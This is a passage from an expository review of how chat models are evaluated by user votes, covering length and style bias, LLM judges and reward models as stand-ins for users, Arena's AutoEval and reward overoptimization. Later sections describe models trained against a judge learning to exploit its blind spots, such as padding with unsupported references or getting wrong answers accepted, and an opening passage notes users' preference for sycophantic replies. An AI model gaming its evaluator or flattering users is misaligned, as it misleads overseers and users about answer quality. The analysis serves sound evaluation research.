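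OpenAI responded partly by promising several default personalities, writing in its first account that "a single default can't capture every preference." Offering this choice respects users' differences, but most people in Ibrahim's experiment chose the sycophantic version after trying all three, and they could not have learned from a few minutes of chat how weeks of it would affect them.

The evaluator can let users set the standard by asking what they want to achieve before they see any answer, and checking later whether they achieved it. Neither model's answer can then influence the standard. This works better for users with a specific goal, such as buying a television or getting a passing grade, than for users who ask for advice because they don't yet know what they want.

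## Whether style is a distortion or part of what users want

Style corrections remove the effect of length without showing why longer answers win. An evaluator who knows what a user was trying to do can check whether a longer answer helped.

Users may prefer a longer answer for reasons other than its length. For example, a traveler asks whether a ticket is refundable. Model A explains the airline's rule correctly in 150 words, while model B gets it wrong in 50. Model A wins because its answer is correct, and a 50-word version of that answer would have won just as often.

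Length can also make an answer better. If someone asks how to replace a light switch and only the longer answer tells them to turn off the power first, the extra words are the reason to prefer it.

The extra words may instead impress voters without helping them. For example, if two answers both say to boil an egg for seven minutes, the one that adds a paragraph on the nutritional value of eggs may look more expert.

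Suppose an evaluator collects 100 votes on each kind of question, and the longer answer wins 60 each time. A regression on length and votes alone has the same data in all three cases, so it attributes the whole lead to length and adjusts the win rate from 60% to 50%. That is right for the egg questions. On the ticket questions, the adjustment removes A's credit for being correct, and on the switch questions, it discounts a safety step as extra length.

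The evaluator could add correctness to the regression, but most chat prompts have no answer key. Editing the answers works more generally. Cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one would have a different result in each case:

| Why the longer answer wins | Votes after the cut | Usefulness after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| It is also the correct one (ticket) | Same | Same |
| It includes a needed step (switch) | Fewer | Lower |
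| The padding impresses voters (egg) | Fewer | Same |

Extra length is sometimes needed and sometimes useless. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured what models leave out when told that the user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. The share of optional items fell further, from 45% to 23%, so the model cut proportionally more of the less important material, but it still left out things the user needed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were longer, but preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria that matter for safety.

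### Rankings with and without style

If style mostly distorts votes, removing its effect should bring a ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested this in *What Wins a Vote?* with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on this correction, called style control, changed some models' ranks greatly, moving GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

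But the corrected rankings agreed no better with tests of ability. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the uncorrected ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the index. Controlling for formatting reduced this to 0.70, and controlling for length and features of the language as well reduced it to 0.64. Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven ability measures, though each drop was small enough to be chance. The index also didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so this comparison leaves out the largest changes. These results are weak evidence against the correction, and they concern ability rather than helpfulness.

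Bold text looked more like a distortion than other features did. In conversations with a single user message, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 15.8% higher odds of winning. In longer conversations, the figure was 3.1%. The advantage of a more varied vocabulary changed much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold text may influence someone who votes quickly more than someone who has read several answers. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of voters may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could settle the question.

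### Style against accuracy

Most of the evidence that style misleads judges concerns LLM judges. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test with 500 prompts, and asked the judge for separate verdicts on five criteria as well as an overall one. They repeated this with four judges and calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores:

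| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The same judge gave all the scores, so it may have given high style scores to answers it preferred for other reasons. The top row therefore doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. Correctness also had a high correlation.

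A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers edited the answers themselves. They took the responses of the top-scoring model, a small Llama model with preference training, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again after each kind of edit. The model's score fell by 13% when they put one important factual error in every answer, by 63% when they compressed the answers as much as possible, and by 96% when they rewrote them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone. Few people would want an obnoxious assistant, so the 96% drop is little reason to doubt the judge. The small drop for factual errors is more worrying, although a judge as weak as GPT-4o mini may have missed many of them.

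Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto with their scores on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Scores on HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94, but Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. With eight models, these figures are very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.9.

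Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, came to a much more favorable conclusion about judges. They took five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so models had to write their own answers. An LLM judge compared two models' answers without being shown the correct answer, and chose the one it considered more likely to be correct. They turned these choices into Bradley–Terry ratings and compared the resulting ranking with a ranking by accuracy. They used five judges and ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark.

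The table converts their rank correlations into the approximate percentage of model pairs that each judge put in the right order. Guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3 | Phi-4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 94 | 94 | 86 | 95 | 94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91 | 89 | 91 | 76 | 84 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 93 | 94 | 93 | 80 | 85 |
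| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 92 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 78 | 85 | 91 | 58 | 62 |

With gpt-oss-20b as judge, Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.9 on every benchmark except SimpleQA. SimpleQA is hard to judge without factual knowledge, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of its questions. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings.

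That is surprising, because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. When Remeli and Hardt kept only those comparisons, the ranking still resembled the one by accuracy. Part of the reason was a fault they call echo, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer, repeating itself or inventing new questions. Less accurate models did this more often, so a judge that preferred answers without echo tended to favor the more accurate model.

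To test whether echo changed verdicts, they took 500 pairs without it and added three repetitions of the question and answer to one side. With o3 as judge, answer A won 65% of the time originally, 29% when the repetition was in A, and 81% when it was in B. Among the 108 pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect. The judge apparently relied on presentation when the answers didn't differ in correctness. Here the longer answer usually lost, and most users would probably agree with that verdict.

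The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Remeli and Hardt told the judge to look for the correct answer, while Arena-Hard-Auto asks for a general preference on open-ended prompts. Remeli and Hardt also compared models that differed widely in ability. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models ranged from GPT-4o to Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone. The researchers also dropped models whose accuracy was within a percentage point of another's, so a judge didn't have to be very good to rank the rest correctly.

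Two similar models are harder to rank correctly. Suppose A answers 82 of 100 questions correctly, B answers 80, and both get 75 of the same questions right. Then A alone is right on 7 questions, B alone is right on 5, and on the other 88 they are both right or both wrong. Even if the judge always picks the correct answer when only one model is right, B will win the comparison 53% to 47% if it wins 55% of the other 88 because of its formatting. The same judge could rank 27 very different models almost perfectly and still choose the less accurate of two versions of one model.

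### Edits that keep the content fixed

Soumik tested five LLM judges on 100 pairs of answers that differed only in length or formatting. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded one answer without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. The other 50 presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings, bullets and bold text. In a further 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the percentage for the other.

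| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over prose | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 | 96% |

All five judges recognized missing content, but three also rewarded length that added nothing. A single length correction would therefore suit some judges and not others. However, 16 of the 50 expansions came out shorter than the original.

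Whether the judges' preference for Markdown is a distortion depends on what people prefer. On 30 of the pairs, two human readers, one of them Soumik, chose Markdown 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, and among the judges only GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the readers. Two readers are too few to establish what people prefer, and these two agreed only about half the time. The judges' preference also varied sensibly with the subject. Claude always chose Markdown for math and had no preference in creative writing, where headings and bullets are rarely useful.

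*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also compared judges with people on rewritten answers. Reward models came closest to human choices on structured formatting, with a mismatch of about 15%. The mismatch was over 50% for both vague wording and jargon. If that holds more widely, an evaluator who controls for bullets and headings but not for vagueness is leaving the larger mismatch uncorrected.

Experiments on human voters are rarer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers with instructions to make the analysis excellent, good or intermediate, and the lawyers preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. The better answers were also usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker answer in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked lawyers from the original group to judge again.

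They assumed that being longer helps the better answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If q is the advantage from everything except length and l is the advantage from length, the better answer's lead over 50% is

q + l when it is longer, and q − l when it is shorter

Half the sum of the two leads gives q, and half the difference gives l. By this calculation, length accounted for about 66% of the original advantage. For the 66.9% result, that is about 11 of the 17 points above 50%, so the better answers would get about 56% at equal length.

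Experienced professionals may therefore give length a lot of weight even when judging work in their own field. But Yang and colleagues don't call this a bias. A thorough legal answer needs space to cover exceptions and competing interpretations, and a longer version of a weaker answer may cover more of them too. Their experiment changed length and content together, so it can't separate the effect of padding from that of added substance.

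Some of the weight people give to length when they rate answers seems to reflect what they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants who more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings.

### Comparing models at equal length

An evaluator can avoid estimating the effect of length by comparing models when they write equally long answers. *ODIN* (2024) did this to compare training methods. It trained many versions of a small model with each method, then plotted each version's score against the average length of its answers. The score was

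win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts

against the original model. For each method, the best score at every length forms a curve, and the better method is the one with the higher curve. A method that gains votes only by making answers longer moves along the curve without raising it.

As a further check on the study's result, eight college students compared models trained with two methods at three matched response lengths, about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and preferred the same method at each length. That method used a reward model with two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other to ignore it, and discarded the length output before training the language model.

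However, some of the discarded length signal reflected real preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later experiments in which a two-output design of this kind lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower goal: a reward model may score longer answers higher in general, as long as wordiness alone never makes it score a wrong answer above a right one.

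For two finished models, the evaluator can produce a curve by asking each for answers of several lengths. Suppose A normally writes 400 words and B writes 200, and they get these win rates against the same baseline (the numbers are invented):

| Average length | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 41% | 46% |
| 200 words | 52% | 51% |
| 400 words | 59% | 53% |

A leads B by 59% to 51% when both models answer at their usual lengths. They are almost level at 200 words, and B is better at 100 words. B is therefore the better choice for a phone assistant and A for a research tool, which a single corrected win rate would not show.

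Comparing models at equal length also penalizes padding, because every wasted sentence takes the place of a useful one. The evaluator should match the average length over all prompts, not the length of each answer. Some questions need 30 words and others need 600, and a test that forces both models to write the same amount every time can't measure how well they adjust. Even a complete set of curves doesn't establish which length serves users best, and it doesn't control for formatting or tone.

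### An experiment for one group of users

To find out whether longer answers help a particular group, the evaluator has to vary useful detail and padding separately. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding. After controlling for elaboration, however, each extra 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student understood. The tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling, so the study recommends experiments that vary elaboration and length independently.

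The evaluator could start with real prompts from the group and make four versions of each answer, varying whether it includes the useful details and whether it includes padding. A checker would list the facts and steps in each version to confirm that padding adds none. The evaluator could make a plain and a formatted version in the same way.

Some users would then vote for the version they prefer. Others would each use only one version, and the evaluator would record whether they completed the task, how long it took and what mistakes they made.

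If padding wins votes but the people who use the padded answers do no better or take longer, the padding is a distortion for this group. The evaluator can then trim it from both models' answers, keep all the facts, and repeat the comparison. If model A's win rate against model B falls from 58% to 55%, padding accounted for three percentage points of A's win rate. If bullets win votes and also help people find the right step sooner, the evaluator should leave their effect in the win rate.

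Some stylistic features win votes but make no difference to the task. To find out why, the evaluator can tell new voters that both versions contain the same information and ask which they prefer. If the preference disappears, the earlier voters probably took the style as a sign of better content. If it remains, these users like the style for its own sake, and an evaluator who excludes its effect from the comparison needs a reason other than that voters were misled.

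## Whether a learned judge can stand in for users

Experiments with users and ordinary votes are both slow. A developer who trains several versions of a model in a week can't wait for thousands of people to compare them, and may use a reward model or an LLM judge instead. Such a judge will often fail to predict which of two answers a particular user will choose, because users differ and some vote carelessly, but it may still pick the model that users prefer over a thousand prompts. A judge that predicts single votes fairly well can also pick the wrong model.

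### From single votes to a choice of model

Suppose 1,000 users each vote on one prompt, and 580 prefer model A's answer while 420 prefer model B's. A judge predicts each vote correctly 65% of the time, whichever model the user chose. It reverses 203 of the votes for A and 147 of the votes for B, so it gives A 580 − 203 + 147 = 524 wins, or 52.4%. The judge gets 350 votes wrong but still picks the model most users prefer, because most of its errors cancel out.

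When the error rate is the same for both models' wins,

judge's win rate − 50% = (2 × accuracy − 1) × (users' win rate − 50%)

Here that is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 points. Given enough prompts, any accuracy above 50% keeps the two models in the right order. But the judge shrinks the lead, and a smaller lead is easier to reverse by chance. This judge would put B ahead about one time in six with 400 prompts, and almost never with 4,000.

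Suppose users cast 580 votes for A and 420 for B, and a judge correctly predicts 65% of the votes for A and 85% of the votes for B. The judge is right on 73.4% of all votes, but it reverses 203 votes for A and only 63 for B, so B wins 560 to 440. Using more prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain.

A judge can also rank two models in the wrong order while treating both alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a judge makes the same errors on every model's answers, the true ranking can still be recovered when answers have only two grades, but not always when they have three or more. Suppose good answers earn 2 points, fair ones 1 and poor ones 0, and a judge grades every fair answer as good. Half of model A's answers are good and half are poor, for an average of 1.0. Model B's answers are 10% good, 70% fair and 20% poor, for an average of 0.9. The judge's scores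 average 1.0 for A and 1.6 for B, which wrongly puts B ahead.

Real judges favor particular models. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges' rankings of 63 models with Arena's ranking. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many put it first. They underrated the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which users ranked 27th and the median judge ranked 38th. The more a judge's errors varied from model to model, the worse its ranking tended to be (a correlation of −0.56). Even so, the best judge ordered about 90% of model pairs the same way users did, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well.

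### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test set from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), measured both abilities on the same votes. Reward models and LLM judges had to predict 16,038 Arena votes on 20 language models. Frick, Li and colleagues also trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to find out which measure of a reward model's quality predicts how good a language model it will produce.

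The small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each of nine reward models picked its favorite answer, which was paired with a rejected answer drawn at random from that reward model's ranking. Training on these pairs with DPO produced nine versions of the same language model, one for each reward model. For six days in September 2024, Arena's visitors compared the nine versions with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models.

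| Reward model | Single votes predicted | Rank correlation with users, 20 models | Arena score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
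| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 | – |

A judge's accuracy on single votes best predicted the score of the model trained on its choices, while its rank correlation with users barely predicted it. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 models nearly as users did, but the model trained on its choices was no better than the original, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 1178. InternLM2-7B ranked the 20 models much less well, but the model trained on its choices scored 26 points higher than the original. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points.

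Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy on single votes captures finer distinctions. In their training, a reward model had to choose among 16 answers from one language model, so it gained nothing from knowing which language models people like. The prediction improved when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst, and the correlation peaked at 0.80. They think this is because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. But with only nine reward models, the true correlation could be about 0.3, and they tried only one base model and one training method.

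An evaluator choosing between finished models needs the column that shows how well each judge ranks models. A rule that always picks the longer answer beats Skywork-Gemma-27B by three points at predicting single votes, but it ranks models far worse because it gives too much credit to those that write the most.

The best judge in the study, a group of LLMs, predicted only 68.6% of the votes. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among users. If they split 65 to 35 over the same two answers, no judge can predict more than 65% of their votes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an Arena analysis of 1,460 votes from 2026. Even when all twelve LLM judges in that analysis chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may have shared a bias, or the user may have had unusual tastes, and one vote per pair of answers isn't enough to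 tell which.

### Arena's AutoEval

The most ambitious attempt to replace user votes is AutoEval, from Arena, the company that collects the most votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, to give a new model a provisional place on the leaderboard before users have voted on it. Arena says this takes less than an hour, compared with days for live votes.

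AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. To rate a new model, AutoEval samples prompts from the live site, each with two answers from other models. The new model's answer to each prompt replaces one of those two, and the reward model scores the new answer and the remaining one.

The difference between the scores becomes a soft vote, which is a probability of winning rather than a win or a loss. If the new model's answer scores 1.2 and the other model's scores 0.8, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap of 0.4 into a 60% chance of winning, so the new model gets 0.6 of a win. AutoEval then combines these soft votes with users' votes on the other models and computes the new model's score by Arena's usual method. The leaderboard labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

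Soft votes matter because a reward model always gives the same answer the same score. If the reward model gave the new model a 55% chance of winning on every prompt, counting whole wins would give the new model a 100% win rate. Gera and colleagues found a milder exaggeration in judges that count whole wins. Where users preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Soft votes can also help with LLM judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most likely verdict with the average of its possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average predicted people's choices better in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the most likely verdict was often a tie.

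To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score the models released after that. The rank correlation with the scores from live votes was above 0.98. Arena also checked how often AutoEval picked the better of two models, drawing pairs from more than 40 models. It was right over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 rating points, and every time when the gap was more than 15. When the gap was within 5 points, the live votes couldn't separate the models either, so they couldn't be used to check AutoEval's picks.

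These gaps are small. A lead of 10 points is a win rate of 51.4%, and 15 points is 52.2%, while the 58% win rate in the earlier example is a lead of 56 points. The reward model got these close pairs right, so it can't have been biased much toward either model. Arena also says that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

However, Arena was reporting on its own product, and it sells evaluations. The test also covered three months at most, since the data ended in April and AutoEval launched in July. The reward model learned from Arena's voters and was tested on the same population, so a rank correlation of 0.98 on Arena doesn't show that it could predict which model a hospital's nurses would prefer.

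### Judges without Arena's training

Most evaluators don't have millions of votes, so they use a general-purpose LLM judge. Han and Kim tested five current judges on 4,000 Arena votes from 2025. The votes covered nine language models, and users had a statistically clear favorite in 23 of the 36 model pairs. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement on single votes (kappa) | Pairs of models in users' order | Clear results that matched users' favorite |
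|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is a better measure than raw agreement, which can be high by chance alone. If a judge and the users each choose the first answer 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of prompts even if their choices are unrelated. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes, and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

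Like the 65% judge in the calculation above, Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual users but put nearly all the models in the right order. On 22 of 23 pairs, 25 of their verdicts were enough to find the users' favorite reliably, whereas eight of the pairs took at least 50 of the users' own votes.

Collecting more verdicts did not solve the problem with the other judges. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to settle on the users' favorite on 8 of the 23 pairs, and Luna failed on 16. Their errors tended to favor particular companies. Luna, for example, gave Anthropic's models scores 24.5 percentage points higher than users did. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, so it might have done better with a different setting.

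The cheaper judges matched voters' choices more closely than the larger Claude models did. The larger models may have disagreed with voters for good reasons, such as giving more weight to correctness, though Han and Kim did not test this. Those disagreements are still errors for someone who wants to predict users' choices.

Adding a second judge from another company mainly helped to reveal problems with Luna. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on one. A majority vote of all five judges did worse than either of these two alone. Panels can do well when the models differ enough. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments for a large group of LLM judges comparing 66 models.

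### Near-equal models

A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a judge orders close pairs correctly. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made their errors on different pairs. Judges whose errors were spread evenly over all pairs produced much better rankings than judges whose errors were concentrated on pairs far apart. Putting a very weak item above a very strong one changes a ranking much more than swapping two neighbors, which barely affects it.

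The same thing happened with real judges, which ranked 200 school texts by how easy they were to read. When the order of the two texts was swapped, the small model Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Their rankings still matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69, because Gemma was undecided on texts of similar difficulty but judged the other pairs well enough.

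A learned judge is more reliable for ranking a long list of models than for comparing two versions of one model, which users prefer almost equally. If the judge's errors lower model A's win rate by three points, A still wins when users prefer it 70% of the time, but loses when they prefer it 52% of the time.

### Changing tastes

Arena says that users' preferences keep changing, but some changes don't make a judge less accurate. The Arena voters whom Chen and colleagues studied became harder to satisfy but still preferred the same models, so a judge trained on the older votes would still have picked the preferred model.

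A learned judge becomes misleading when users start to prefer a different kind of answer. Suppose 60% of users chose the longer of two otherwise equal answers when the judge's training votes were collected, but only 45% do a year later. The judge will still give the wordier model a 60% win rate, and an evaluator who looks only at its verdicts can't notice the change.

The evaluator can check whether users' preferences have changed by showing today's users some answer pairs from the judge's training period and comparing their votes with the original ones. The answers are the same, so any shift must come from the voters, though it may reflect new people joining as well as existing users changing their minds. If the votes on old pairs haven't shifted but the judge does badly on recent models, the problem is more likely to be the new answers.

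Arena trains on old votes for breadth and on recent ones to follow the trend. Retraining produces a new judge, which can change a model's score even when none of its answers have changed, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. An evaluator who updates the judge therefore has to rescore both models rather than compare this year's score for A with last year's for B.

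### New kinds of answer

A judge learns from the answers that existed when people voted, so it may undervalue a model that succeeds in an unusual way. In the votes for Preference Proxy Evaluations, the longer answer usually won. On votes where the shorter answer won, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 67.7% to 52.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 64.3% to 45.3%, which is below chance. Any judge that has learned to expect long answers to win will do worse on these exceptions, which would make up most of the wins of a new model that wins votes by being brief.

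How well a learned judge can stand in for users also depends on the task. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that LLM judges could consistently pick the better model on math problems, although it advises against relying fully on any single verdict. LLM judges did much worse on marketing ideas. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), their rank correlation with human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the models. For coding, Arena says that a judge has to consider whether the code works, how well it is written, and how the finished program looks and feels to use. A reward model given only the text of an answer would miss much of that.

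### Checking a judge on a new pair

An evaluator who wants to show that a judge will work on new models has to leave whole models out of the judge's training data. If the evaluator only sets aside a random fifth of the votes, every model still appears in training, and the judge can do well by learning which models' styles people like. Arena's cutoff by release date avoids this problem, though a company's new model may still resemble its old ones.

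A test can also hold out a whole class of models. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, reweighted the questions in ordinary benchmarks so that the scores would reproduce a preference ranking. They fitted the weights on small and medium-sized models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. Two reward models stood in for users who care about helpfulness. With one, the reweighted benchmark put 77.8% of pairs in the right order, up from 54.2% without the weights. With the other, it ordered only 62.0% correctly. How well the method transfers to larger models can therefore depend on which preferences it is meant to reproduce.

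The test pairs should also be about as close in quality as the pair being compared. A developer with users' votes on ten past upgrades of a model can check how often the judge would have picked the version that users preferred. Ten upgrades are a small sample, but the judge's record on them is a better guide to its accuracy on the eleventh than its record at ranking 60 unrelated models.

The test also needs to include models that would expose a bias in the judge. In Han and Kim's data, Flash-Lite and Haiku gave Google's and OpenAI's models higher scores than users did, and gave Anthropic's lower ones. Users also put the Google and OpenAI models in the top four places and the Anthropic models in the bottom three. The two judges may have exaggerated real differences, which is harmless here, or they may mark down anything that reads like Claude. Either would produce a nearly perfect ranking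 of these nine models, so distinguishing between them requires testing a Claude model that users rate highly.

The most direct check is to collect some user votes on the new pair and count the judge's errors separately for each model's wins. With 200 votes, an evaluator could easily detect a judge that reverses 35% of A's wins and 15% of B's. A 5-point difference between the two error rates would be too small to detect with that many votes, yet it could change which model the judge favors when users split 52% to 48%. A few hundred votes can therefore justify using the judge on thousands more prompts when the lead is large. When the lead is small, the evaluator needs either many more votes or a record of the judge getting similarly close pairs right.

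## When the judge learned from the same preferences as the model

A judge with a good record on earlier models can fail on a new model if the developer trained it to score well with that judge, or with another judge that learned from the same votes. Holding out the prompts doesn't prevent this, because a judge's mistakes usually involve features that can appear in an answer to any prompt.

Suppose voters often chose answers with a list of references because careful answers tended to have one. A reward model trained on those votes may give extra points for any list of references. A language model trained to score well on that reward model will add references whether or not they support anything. It will do the same on held-out prompts, and the reward model will give it the same extra points.

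### A 60% win between equal models

Suppose users prefer model A to model B on exactly half of all prompts. A went through preference training, B did not, and the judge learned from the same votes as A. When users prefer A's answer, the judge agrees 90% of the time. When they prefer B's answer, the judge still picks A's 30% of the time. Then

judge's win rate for A = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

This judge agrees with users on 80% of prompts, well above the 68.6% that the best judge reached on Arena votes in tests by Frick and colleagues. Its result would usually fall between 55% and 65% with 400 prompts and between 59.5% and 60.5% with 40,000, so adding prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its error.

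If the judge had wrongly picked A on only 10% of B's wins, instead of 30%, it would have reported a 50% win rate for A. A's reported lead comes from the extra 20 points of error, which training can create by filling A's answers with features that the judge overrates. If A's real win rate is w, the judge with the 30% error rate reports 0.3 + 0.6w. It would call the models equal if users preferred A only a third of the time. If it reported the 58% from the earlier example, A's real win rate would be about 47%, and users would be slightly better off with B.

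If both models were trained against the same judge, its errors raise both models' scores. The comparison then tends to favor whichever model has learned more of the features the judge overrates.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on school math problems, which have known answers. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model answer problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it with DPO on the answers it had accepted and rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by having it answer without reasoning first. On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's error hardly changed, so the judge's reward had caused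 the rise in accepted wrong answers.

A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so it has fewer chances to do so when most answers are right. When Zhou let models reason step by step, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the judge overstated their accuracy by 9 to 13 points instead of 74.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Most preferences have no answer key, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the users with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true preference. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score is called the proxy reward.

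They then raised the proxy reward of a GPT-3 model's answers in two ways and tracked how the gold reward changed. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes which answers users see without changing the language model itself.

To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

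KL = average of log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

Here π is the probability of an answer after optimization, π_start is its probability from the starting model, and the average runs over answers from the optimized model. If those answers are typically 55 times as likely as they were at the start, KL is about 4. For best-of-n, KL depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d is the square root of KL, and the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

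best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For example, using best-of-n with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold reward by 0.83 standard deviations, and picking the best of 150 raises it by 1.00. Picking the best of 22,000 raises it by only 0.75, even though the proxy score is the highest of the three. Optimization past the peak is called overoptimization.

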